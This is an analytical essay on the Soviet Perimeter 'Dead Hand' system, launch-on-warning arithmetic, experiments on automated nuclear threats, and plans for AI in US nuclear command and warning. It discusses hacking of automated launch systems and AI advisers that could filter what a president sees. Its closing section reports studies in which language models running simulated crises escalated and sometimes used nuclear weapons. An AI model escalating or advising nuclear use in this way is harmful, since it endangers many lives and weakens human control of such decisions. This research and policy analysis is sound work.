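A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a leader thinks an alarm has probability *p* of being real. If the attack is real and he waits, his country will still retaliate with probability *s*. Suppose he also thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be exactly as bad as failing to retaliate for a real attack. Launching would start a war by mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and waiting would leave a real attack unanswered with probability *p*(1 − *s*), so launching seems better to him only if *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *s*).

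A leader who thinks his ability to retaliate has a 20% chance of surviving an attack will launch once he is more than 56% sure the alarm is real. If a system like Perimeter raises that chance to 90%, he will launch only if he is more than 91% sure. Many alarms that would lead to war at the first threshold would not at the second.

The result depends on how much worse the leader considers a mistaken war than an unanswered attack. If he considers it ten times as bad, he will wait until he is about 93% sure even without Perimeter. At least one Soviet leader may have felt this way. During an exercise in 1972, officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button to launch missiles. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev "trembled" and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

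### Whether fear of losing the ability to retaliate causes haste

Surikov's testimony supports the first premise. He told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an American attack and respond effectively, if at all. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, also links vulnerability to the danger of a mistaken launch. He argues that the United States and Russia would not reduce this danger by each cutting its high-alert missile force to about 500 warheads, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

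But Surikov thought this vulnerability led Soviet planners towards pre-emption, striking first when an enemy seems about to attack. He called launch on warning a much less attractive fallback, because by then the United States would already have fired its missiles. A leader who thinks this way wants to destroy enemy missiles before they can kill his own people, and Perimeter could not do that because it was built only to retaliate.

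Surikov may have overstated the case for pre-emption. Burr and Savranskaya report that it was never official Soviet doctrine and that Brezhnev gave it up even as an option in 1980. But the idea outlasted the Soviet Union. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a report by the news agency Interfax in which Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, said that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to abandon its doctrine of retaliation and adopt pre-emption. The same report said that Russia had modernised Perimeter. Yesin may have been trying to discourage the deployment, but he evidently didn't think an updated Perimeter made pre-emption unnecessary.

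### What Perimeter could guarantee

Of the three weaknesses Surikov described, Perimeter dealt mainly with communications. It protected the launch order but did not protect the missiles. If an attack had already destroyed the silos, the missiles in them could not have launched, even if the command rockets had broadcast the order.

Perimeter would have been most useful if the Americans had struck Moscow before the missile fields. If a nearby submarine had hit Moscow first, Perimeter would have had roughly twenty minutes to launch the remaining missiles before American land-based missiles reached the silos. If the Americans had timed their warheads to arrive everywhere at once, the system could have launched only mobile missiles and any others that survived.

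The Soviet Union also strengthened its ability to retaliate in other ways, but this didn't reduce its interest in launching on warning. Burr and Savranskaya describe political leaders who understood how destructive a nuclear war would be and insisted on a real option to retaliate. The military and the defence industry hardened silos and improved warning and command systems, including command rockets. In the same period, defence leaders put more emphasis on launch on warning. This shows that a government can invest in secure retaliation and still keep the option to launch on warning. It doesn't prove that secure retaliation fails to calm leaders, because better warning systems also made launch on warning more practical.

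### Whether a leader would have trusted it enough to wait

Nobody has described a real alarm in which a Soviet or Russian leader switched Perimeter on and then decided to wait. The system was not yet in service during the September 1983 alarm. It was in service when the Norwegian rocket caused an alarm in 1995, but according to accounts of that day, radar tracking ended the alert. The claim that Perimeter restrained leaders is therefore about its purpose and likely effect, and nobody has shown that it changed a decision.

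A leader would also have had to believe that the system's sensors would survive long enough to work, that its rockets would fly and that the officers underground would do what he expected. If doubts on these points lowered his estimate of the chance of retaliation from 90% to 50%, the model's threshold for launching would fall from 91% to 67%.

Officers in the crew can refuse to launch, which protects against faulty sensors but makes retaliation less certain, and that certainty is supposed to calm the leader. Removing the officers would make retaliation more certain, but it would also make an accidental launch more likely. The Soviet generals who rejected the automatic trigger apparently preferred to accept some uncertainty.

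Hoffman's account suggests another way the system could have reduced pressure. A leader with six to ten minutes to decide could hand the decision to the officers in the bunker instead of launching missiles himself. This seems psychologically plausible, and the relief wouldn't depend on his being sure of retaliation. But handing over a decision is easier than making it, so a leader might also have switched the system on too readily.

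### What false signals could do

According to RAND, an inadvertent nuclear conflict with Russia could begin in three main ways: Dead Hand could falsely indicate an attack, the early warning system could give a false alarm, or a conventional war near Russia's borders could escalate.

Perimeter had better protection against false alarms than a policy of launching on warning, because it would order a launch only after detecting nuclear explosions. Sunlight on clouds and a Norwegian research rocket both set off false alarms in the warning system, but neither would have shaken the ground or raised radiation levels at the station. If Perimeter had been on during those alarms and had worked as designed, it should not have ordered a launch.

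The conditions could still have been met without an American attack. A stolen or faulty nuclear weapon exploding in Moscow might have killed the leaders, cut the lines and set off the sensors all at once. In a conventional war, bombing could have cut communications, leaving only the explosion sensors and the crew to prevent a launch. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

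Even a small risk of this kind could outweigh the benefit. Suppose a leader facing a serious false alarm would launch by mistake one time in 100 without Perimeter and one time in 1,000 with it. Perimeter then reduces the overall danger only if its own chance of launching by mistake is below 0.9% each time leaders switch it on. If they also switch it on in nine tense moments without an alarm for every false alarm, the limit falls to 0.09%. Nobody outside the Russian military knows whether Perimeter meets that standard, and the Russian military may not know either.

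### Whether secrecy defeated the purpose

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich later told Hoffman that this was "utter stupidity", because a retaliation system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Characters in the film *Dr. Strangelove* make the same complaint about a Soviet doomsday machine. Hoffman called the secrecy a dangerous mistake. American planners who hoped to paralyse the Soviet Union by killing its leaders did not know that retaliation might follow anyway. Hoffman had no proof of Moscow's motive, but guessed that officials feared the Americans would find the system and target it.

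This objection is strong if Perimeter was meant to deter the United States. It is much weaker against Thompson's argument, which is about Soviet leaders, who knew about the system. A system meant only to calm its owners would not need to be public. But secrecy could still have weakened the calming effect, because a Soviet leader who knew that the Americans were unaware of Perimeter had more reason to think they might try a surprise attack, and so more reason to believe an alarm.

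### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Yarynich assumed that an automated system would impress an enemy that knew about it. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Their scenario was very different, with a hypothetical system that protects a Russian invasion, whereas Perimeter was meant to answer an attack on the Soviet Union.

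The argument starts from an idea of Thomas Schelling, an American theorist of nuclear strategy. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. In a game of chicken, where two cars drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can solve this problem by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then knows that only he can prevent the crash. A leader who gives a computer control of nuclear weapons would be doing something similar, because the computer would launch them even if doing so were irrational.

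Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In the human-controlled treatment, he had given the order to the military. In the automated treatment, AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's early warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both treatments, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

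The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British citizens as participants, with about half assigned to each nuclear threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. It omitted a sentence from the first study saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because the sentence might have exaggerated the difference. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of the British parliament as participants, who all saw both nuclear threats in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

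| Response | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | Higher, by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

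In 2023, 20% of the public strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when a human controlled it. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or human-controlled. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Nuclear threats also worked against the country making them, because they made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly add to this backlash.

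The results from parliament are the most relevant to policy but also the weakest. A difference of 9 points among 117 people amounts to about ten members. On the full seven-point scale, support for crossing the line moved by only 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. If researchers test three independent outcomes and none has a real effect, there is still about a 14% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test. It is also odd that members were more willing to back down even though they found the threat no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or thought they could more easily explain to voters why they had given in to a machine.

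The experiments also left out the problem of convincing an enemy that the automated system is real, because participants were told that it existed and was on. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a government would struggle to prove this, because it would not show an enemy its source code and would have a reason to bluff. They think an uncertain threat might still work if the enemy believed there was a reasonable chance that it was true.

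These findings give some support to Yarynich's view that an automatic system could deter an enemy who knows about it, but they don't support the claim that such systems calm the leaders who have them. The participants played the side receiving the threat, so the findings don't show whether a leader with an automated system waits longer before launching. The imaginary system also reacts to early warning data before any nuclear explosion, which exposes it to the kind of false alarm that Perimeter was designed to wait out. That danger is useful to a leader trying to frighten an enemy because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a target who fears an accident may be more likely to give in.

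### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own version of the Soviet system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, they argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. They also argued that an attack could cripple the American command system before a president gave an order, and that an enemy who expected this might be tempted to try. Lowther and McGiffin suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which they admitted might seem unfathomable.

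Their reasoning resembles that of the Soviet planners, but Perimeter did not need AI, because sensors and a few fixed rules are enough to detect nuclear explosions and a broken communications link. AI would be more useful for recognising an attack before the warheads land. A machine that launched on that basis would be launching on warning, and could act on a false alarm before a person had time to correct it.

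Even specialists who favour more AI in nuclear systems mostly reject automatic launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, but that accountable humans must make the moral decision to use the weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think NATO countries should avoid automated launch, even though it might be useful for making threats. They expect a system based on machine learning to be harder to understand than Perimeter, and they worry about hacking. An enemy might break in to prevent retaliation, or a third party might try to start a war between two other countries. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not be enough to protect it, as the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz showed.

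Lowther and McGiffin have a reasonable answer to some of this. A president who decides in a few minutes on uncertain warning can also make a catastrophic mistake, and a system that waited for explosions might relieve him of that choice. But the United States already has other ways to make retaliation likely, such as submarines at sea. Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior American commanders also had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and detected nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this the American version of the doomsday machine. Its conditions were almost the same as Perimeter's, but commanders made the decision.

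### Why Russia has more reason to automate

Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian arms control at the State Department, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that automation would add substantial risk for the United States and bring very little benefit. American forces train extensively to carry out a president's order, and the government has planned for an attack that kills its leaders. He thinks Russia built Dead Hand because its leaders did not trust their people to use the weapons and its military was less professional. He says an automated system might be preferable for Russia.

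If Hoffman is right about the officers in the bunker, Soviet leaders trusted them with the final decision, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. But there were few of those officers, and the command rockets bypassed the much larger number of crews at the missile sites. Perimeter seems to have made a launch depend on the obedience of fewer people.

Geography also made the Soviet Union more vulnerable. Moscow faced a short-range threat, and Burr and Savranskaya note that the country could not easily deploy submarines, so it relied more on land-based missiles.

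In the model used above, if Perimeter raised a Soviet leader's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 20% to 60%, the leader's threshold for launching would rise from 56% to 71%. If a similar system raised an American president's estimate from 90% to 95%, the president's threshold would rise only from 91% to 95%. Both countries would run the risk that the system might fail, but with these numbers the Soviet Union would gain much more for taking it.

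A country with secure forces and a reliable chain of command therefore has little to gain from a Dead Hand, while one that fears a disarming strike has more to gain. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces partly for this reason. New American weapons or sensors that made Russia's leaders and missiles easier to destroy would give Moscow a stronger motive to take people out of the decision to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz also propose a treaty against automated launch, though they concede that verifying it might be impossible.

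## Plans to use AI in missile warning and nuclear decision support

American plans for AI in nuclear command and control are far more limited than a system like Perimeter. In March 2025 STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that a person would stay in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation, Hays (2026) interprets the testimony as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in the nuclear system.

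Much of the dispute over these plans concerns Cotton's word "accelerate". Faster computing could give a president more time to think or let commanders launch sooner. AI that detects launches or tracks missiles could also lower or raise the danger, and hardly any evidence yet shows which effect is stronger.

### What the United States already uses

*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) summarised a February 2025 workshop in Washington with 30 officials, academics and other specialists. Participants agreed that the American system already used AI, mainly in early warning and signal processing. But much of what they meant by AI seems to have been "classic AI", which follows programmed rules. Their example was software that merges warning data from several command centres, as NORAD's computers did in 1979. They thought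 the United States was probably also exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

This finding conflicts with the view of Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The two meanings of "AI" explain part of the conflict, because the use of rule-based software does not contradict his view. In a background paper for the workshop, however, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson write that AI in this field generally means machine learning, and that the American military has for years used narrow AI tools on signals intelligence and early warning data, partly inside NC3. Their account is harder to reconcile with Shanahan's, but they name no system, so outsiders cannot check it.

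The clearest case of machine learning close to nuclear decisions is sorting satellite photographs. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT writes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of the first processing because there are far too many images for people to examine. The military uses those images to choose many of its nuclear and conventional targets. Long, a former strategic stability official on the Joint Staff, says this has not produced risky results so far. He thinks it may help prevent errors like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

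Current work also includes network defence. Depp and Scharre (2024), then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could reduce nuclear risk if governments used it properly. Asked to revisit the argument in a June 2026 interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), they said nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. Their one example of progress was cybersecurity for NC3.

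The table separates what these sources document from what officials and specialists plan, propose or are still studying.

| Task | Documented use | Planned, proposed or under study |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Rule-based merging of sensor data | Learned systems that tell missiles from debris and reflected sunlight |
| Satellite images | Machine learning for first processing | Near-real-time tracking of mobile launchers |
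| Network defence | Some work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Software agents that detect attacks and restore connections on their own |
| Communications | None | Satellites with a design that leaves room for AI |
| Maintenance and logistics | Unclear | Predicting faults, managing supplies, updating codes |
| War planning | Conventional modelling tools, for example for bomber routes | AI that drafts new options during a crisis |
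| Advice to the president | A paper binder of options | Software that finds information, compares options or recommends one |
| Decision to launch | None | American policy rules it out |

Most entries in the right-hand column are far from entering service. The American NC3 system consists of more than 200 programmes, and much of it is too old to run AI. In July 2025 the Space Force's procurement arm awarded $2.8 billion for the first two of a new series of communications satellites, which Hays expects to replace the current ones by the 2030s. Workshop participants considered the slow pace useful because it gives the government time to decide where AI belongs. In February 2025 they knew of no official American guidance for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3 or comparing it with a simpler change that might achieve the same result.

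### What secrecy hides

Before a system can become part of NC3, the Pentagon has to certify that it will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. Hays notes that the certification rules are classified, so outsiders don't know what error rate the Pentagon would accept or whether a machine-learning system could pass. They also have no baseline for comparison, because no current false alarm rate for American missile warning seems to be public.

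The United States already has trouble certifying warning satellites, for reasons that have little to do with AI. It is moving from a few expensive satellites to large networks of cheaper ones, some of them commercial, and is launching them faster than it can decide how to certify them. Data from the established infrared satellites might be enough to wake the president. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to poorer data from uncertified sensors, especially if AI has combined it with data from the established satellites.

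Even less is publicly known about Russia's plans. Depp and Scharre note that senior Russian officials called Perimeter "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018, but neither description shows that it now uses machine learning. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) reports disagreement about whether Poseidon exists yet and how close it is to deployment. The drone would need a good deal of automation to navigate, but that isn't evidence that Russia uses AI in missile warning or nuclear decision-making.

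The specialists at the 2025 workshop relied on a small amount of public information about China's armed forces. They described a military that wants "intelligent" warfare under increasingly central command, and said that Xi Jinping might or might not share its enthusiasm for AI. Some thought that China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its forces, a fear that could also be a motive for using AI in NC3. This evidence does not show that China has such a system in service.

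Secrecy about nuclear uses of AI can be dangerous even if no country has automated its launch decisions. According to the workshop summary, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI. Participants worried that a government might wrongly believe its rival had connected early warning to automatic launch. In a crisis, that government would expect its rival to respond to any false alarm within minutes, and might decide that it could not wait either.

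### Fewer false alarms, or different ones

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it mainly to reduce false alarms. Hays reports that researchers are exploring the use of AI to distinguish real threats from space debris and from reflected sunlight, which caused a false alarm in the Soviet system in 1983. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories among clutter.

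Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, says designers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. The lack of real attacks also limits testing. Suppose an AI system reviewed 3,000 recorded events that looked suspicious but were harmless, and labelled all of them correctly. If its actual false alarm rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so its developers could be fairly confident that the rate was lower than that. They could not do the same calculation for missed attacks, because there are no recorded attacks to test the system on.

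Designers can always reduce a warning system's false alarms by raising its threshold for reporting an attack. If false alarms fell by half after an AI upgrade, the system might have become better at telling missiles from sunlight, or it might only have a higher threshold. Only its performance on real attacks would show which, and test launches are a poor substitute.

Long is less worried. He points out that American computers already process infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation, so the choice is between two partly automated systems. He judges the added risk of a false alarm from AI to be "likely modest". His time on the Joint Staff makes his opinion worth taking seriously, but he publishes no error rates to support it. He is right to compare AI with the existing system, a comparison that many warnings about AI omit.

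He proposes that AI might combine sensor data with intelligence about an enemy's readiness and submarine patrols. In principle this should make the estimated chance of an attack more accurate, but it could also create a new kind of error. Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 10,000, a suspicious heat signal multiplies them by 100, and reports of unusual enemy readiness multiply them by another 10. The machine would report odds of 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of attack. A president who knew about the enemy's readiness, but not that the estimate already included it, might count it a second time by multiplying the odds by 10 again, and conclude that the chance was 50%.

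Depp and Scharre raise a related problem of wording. An algorithm trained to recognise missiles being fuelled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what it detected and might prompt an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion about the enemy's intentions and could be wrong even if the detection was correct. They also ask whether officers should see the raw data behind a result. In the example above, the raw data would let officers see what the machine had already counted.

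Depp and Scharre suggest applying the rule of independent confirmation to AI by using two systems with different algorithms and training data. This would help if one system were flawed or someone tried to deceive it. It would help much less if both systems analysed data from the same satellite, since unusual light could fool both. They would also share errors if their designers had relied on the same simulated attacks.

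### Who would use three saved minutes

Hays argues that if AI clarified the warning data sooner, there would be time for longer conferences with more people. Horowitz makes a similar argument from psychology. People under time pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgements, and earlier detection could leave time for slower, more careful ones.

Suppose a satellite detects missiles 25 minutes before they land, and sending an order and launching takes seven minutes. That leaves 18 minutes for the decision. Warning officers use four of them to assess the data, staff take seven to reach and brief the president, and the president has seven to deliberate. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, at least four groups could use the three minutes saved.

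| Who uses the three minutes | Assessment | Reaching and briefing the president | Deliberation | Deadline for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 4 | 7 | 7 | Minute 18 |
| The president | 1 | 7 | 10 | Minute 18 |
| Staff, to find more advisers | 1 | 10 | 7 | Minute 18 |
| Warning officers, to check the AI's result | 4 | 7 | 7 | Minute 18 |
| Commanders, to launch earlier | 1 | 7 | 7 | Minute 15 |

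The president would gain 43% more time to deliberate in the second row and none in the last. Commanders have reason to prefer the last row, because launching earlier leaves a margin for delays and lets more missiles escape. But it would also leave less time to consider independent confirmation from radars, which in Blair's timeline may not come until about 14 minutes after the satellite detects an attack. A confirmation that late would leave the president four minutes before a deadline at minute 18, but only one before a deadline at minute 15.

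Faster analysis of satellite data also saves time only at the start of the process, when the evidence is weakest. It gives a president three more minutes then, which would be useful for finding the defence secretary or telephoning Moscow. But the warheads would not come into the radars' view any sooner, so the president would have no more time after radar confirmation.

AI would probably save less than three minutes. In Blair's timeline, the officers report three minutes after detection, and the computers use only part of that time. To save all three minutes, the military would have to take most of the checking away from the officers, and it was officers who noticed in 1979 and 1980 that the numbers on their screens made no sense.

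Participants at the 2025 workshop feared that AI could shorten deliberation, because quick analyses encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. At the second meeting, in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay can be useful because it gives diplomats time to talk and lets a crisis cool. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, by contrast, calls for an "AI-first" military and treats adoption as a race. It covers the armed forces in general and does not show what nuclear planners intend. But Horowitz thinks faster conventional war could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards giving commanders advance permission to fire, because leaders might fear losing before they could decide anything.

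The 2025 workshop noted that there are other ways to gain time. Giving up launch on warning would gain hours, compared with minutes from AI, but a real attack would then probably destroy the land-based missiles. AI is attractive partly because it could provide more time without forcing anyone to choose between gaining time and protecting those missiles.

### Tracking missiles and submarines

AI could also change how confident each side is that it can retaliate. Horowitz describes how it might expose second-strike forces. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers continuously, while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence fast enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines going out on patrol. A US Navy research group has already sought to build large ocean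 datasets and train algorithms to track better than people can.

A government that could rely on these tools to show an enemy fueling or dispersing its missiles would have reason to doubt an alarm that came without such preparations. But if it did see preparations, it might be tempted to destroy the missiles before launch. Shanahan argues that the enemy, afraid of losing its hidden weapons, would also have more reason to strike first.

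An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides might judge the same tracking system differently. A country has 100 mobile launchers. An attacker has a 50% chance of locating each one at the right moment and destroys 90% of those it locates, so about 55 survive. If AI raises the chance of locating a launcher to 95%, only about 14 or 15 survive. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the attacker's chance of destroying all 100 is still less than one in a million, so it should expect terrible retaliation and not attack. However, the number of launchers the owner can expect to survive an attack has fallen by almost three quarters. The owner may decide to keep more missiles ready to fire, which makes a false alarm more dangerous even though nobody has a rational motive to attack.

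Horowitz doubts tracking will become this good soon. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker has to locate them, send their positions to its weapons and hit them all at about the same time. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be 20 km away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived. Small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily send messages. Horowitz thinks tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a very large number of sensors and much better batteries.

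A country whose nuclear forces are being tracked can use AI too. Depp and Scharre expect it to make second-strike forces more resilient, and specialists at the 2025 workshop suggested that China might use it to predict where American sensors are looking and hide its launchers from them. So better tracking may not make these forces more vulnerable in the long run. The danger is probably greatest if one side believes that the other has made a breakthrough, whether or not it has. A country can't easily prove that its AI is bad at finding submarines, and it has little reason to try.

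### From a binder to an adviser

American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or Black Book. Long describes small steps that could turn it into an AI adviser. Staff could put its pages on a tablet, add three-dimensional displays, and link them to databases so that the president could look things up without asking an officer. The software might then infer from those searches what the president really wanted to know. Finally, it could recommend a course of action with reasons for and against.

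Each step may seem reasonable on its own, which makes it hard to say where to stop. Long thinks each one probably adds risk. The largest change seems to come when the software begins to infer what the president wants, because it then selects what the president sees instead of supplying what someone asked for. If an officer brings the wrong page, the officer can explain why and other advisers can object, but if software leaves something out, the president might not realise it.

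Supporters have a serious case for using AI in the later steps. Hays suggests that it could model how a conflict might escalate, simulate an enemy's reactions and point out options that tired people had missed. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also hopes it could model escalation. A president with seven minutes to decide and no experience of nuclear war could use help. But participants in the 2025 workshop put predicting enemy behaviour among the riskier uses, because there is little data to train or test it on. Predictions of when a pump will wear out are much easier to check, and most specialists regard maintenance as a safe place to begin.

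Requiring a human in the loop leaves open what that person must do. Depp and Scharre ask whether it would be acceptable for a person simply to hand the president an algorithm's recommendation, or whether that person would have to understand the data and form a judgement first. American policy requires a human for actions "critical to informing" the president's decision, which might allow either.

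Advice from AI could also reach the president without anyone noticing. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a conventional war, and the summary might later shape a briefing on nuclear options. Shanahan considers this indirect route a more immediate concern than AI inside NC3, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear choices. Disclosure would help only if every office that handled the assessment passed it on. Shanahan notes that the air force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many others feed into them.

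### Horowitz's argument about trust over time

Horowitz argues that the optimists and the pessimists may both be right about the same system at different points in its life. He sees the gap between how reliable people think an AI system is and how reliable it really is as the important factor.

He describes three periods. In the first, automation bias, people expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes. In the second, the trust gap, disappointments and accidents have lowered their expectations while the technology has kept improving, so they rely on it less than they should. He compares this to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles had matured. In the third, calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

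In a hypothetical example, an AI system reviews suspicious events and advises officers whether to report an attack. Officers working alone would wrongly report 20 out of 1,000 false alarms as attacks. An early version of the AI would wrongly confirm 50, and a later version only one.

| What the officers do | False alarms wrongly reported as attacks, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Work without AI | 20 |
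| Follow the early version | 50 |
| Ignore the later version | 20 |
| Follow the later version | 1 |

The early version more than doubles the number of errors and the later one nearly eliminates them, so someone who studied only one period would be wrong about the other.

In this example, officers who follow a bad system do much worse than before it arrived, while those who ignore a good one do no worse. Horowitz likewise expects the greatest danger in the first period, and suggests that slight distrust of an effective system could be useful protection in missile warning. This favours introducing AI slowly, as long as the existing system works tolerably well.

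It is less clear whether warning officers would ever reach the third period. Officers usually learn within minutes that an alarm was false, so they could develop well-founded trust in the machine's ability to dismiss false alarms. But no officer has ever learned how well it recognises a real attack, so their trust in that ability could remain a guess. Software updates could also restart the cycle, because a new version may behave differently from the one officers have learned to trust.

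Horowitz calls his model notional and accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of exaggerated hopes. He also expects training to shorten the dangerous phase. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to overrate it. A general who has used a chatbot for a few months might be a worse judge of a warning system than one who has used similar software for years or has never used any.

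The model is more worrying when combined with his view of which countries will take risks. As with automated launch, he expects the temptation to rely on AI for nuclear warning to be stronger for countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, than for the United States. He expects the same of authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers. If he is right, some of the first governments to rely on AI for warning would have small forces and short warning times, and would be using the technology while it was still immature.

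### How much of this is evidence

Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, because militaries have only begun to adopt it. The behaviour of earlier automated systems is well documented, as are the weaknesses of AI elsewhere, such as unreliable results in situations that differ from the training data. Any conclusion drawn from this evidence about whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war is expert judgement.

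Most published judgements are negative. In February 2025 Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, used a chatbot to search for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons. He found several hundred, mostly negative in tone (Lin 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). He left out articles by or about the American military and ignored uses in arms control, so the search excluded some of the writers most likely to favour using AI. Horowitz cites a growing number of studies of the risks, including several from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The size of this literature shows that many specialists are worried, but many of them reason from the same few cases, especially Petrov's.

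The specialists also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they often assess different things. Long compares one AI warning tool with the software it would replace, and finds little extra risk. Shanahan considers hundreds of connected systems in which small errors could spread, and is more pessimistic. Depp and Scharre think the result depends on policy. They favour AI that improves warning, but want the United States to reject automatic launch and to promise never to put nuclear weapons on drones that are meant to return. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer, and advised judging each use separately.

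Analysts also disagree about how carefully armed forces will behave. Horowitz observes that many pessimistic arguments assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control. These are good reasons to doubt that any general would hand early warning entirely to an algorithm, but weaker reasons to expect that more limited uses of AI will go well. NORAD also wanted a system that worked, yet in 1979 it tested software on its live warning computer.

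Some of the missing evidence would not be hard to produce. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing officers and AI together under realistic conditions, including false alarms and deliberate deception. The Pentagon could also run a new system beside the old one for several years, without letting the AI influence anyone, and compare their errors. Such a trial would show whether the new system produced fewer false alarms and how much time it could save officers. It couldn't show how a president would use that time, and the results would almost certainly be secret.

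## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Any results from testing AI advice on real nuclear planners are secret. The public evidence comes from researchers who put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into simulated crises. One study became famous in February 2026 for the claim that models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, a figure that is easy to misread. In another study, researchers asked one of the same models for advice in nuclear crises almost 30,000 times, and the model hardly ever recommended using a nuclear weapon.

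This research began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter summarise the design and results in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each country chose from 27 actions. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the whole game, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict when a model would escalate. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model not trained on human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer.

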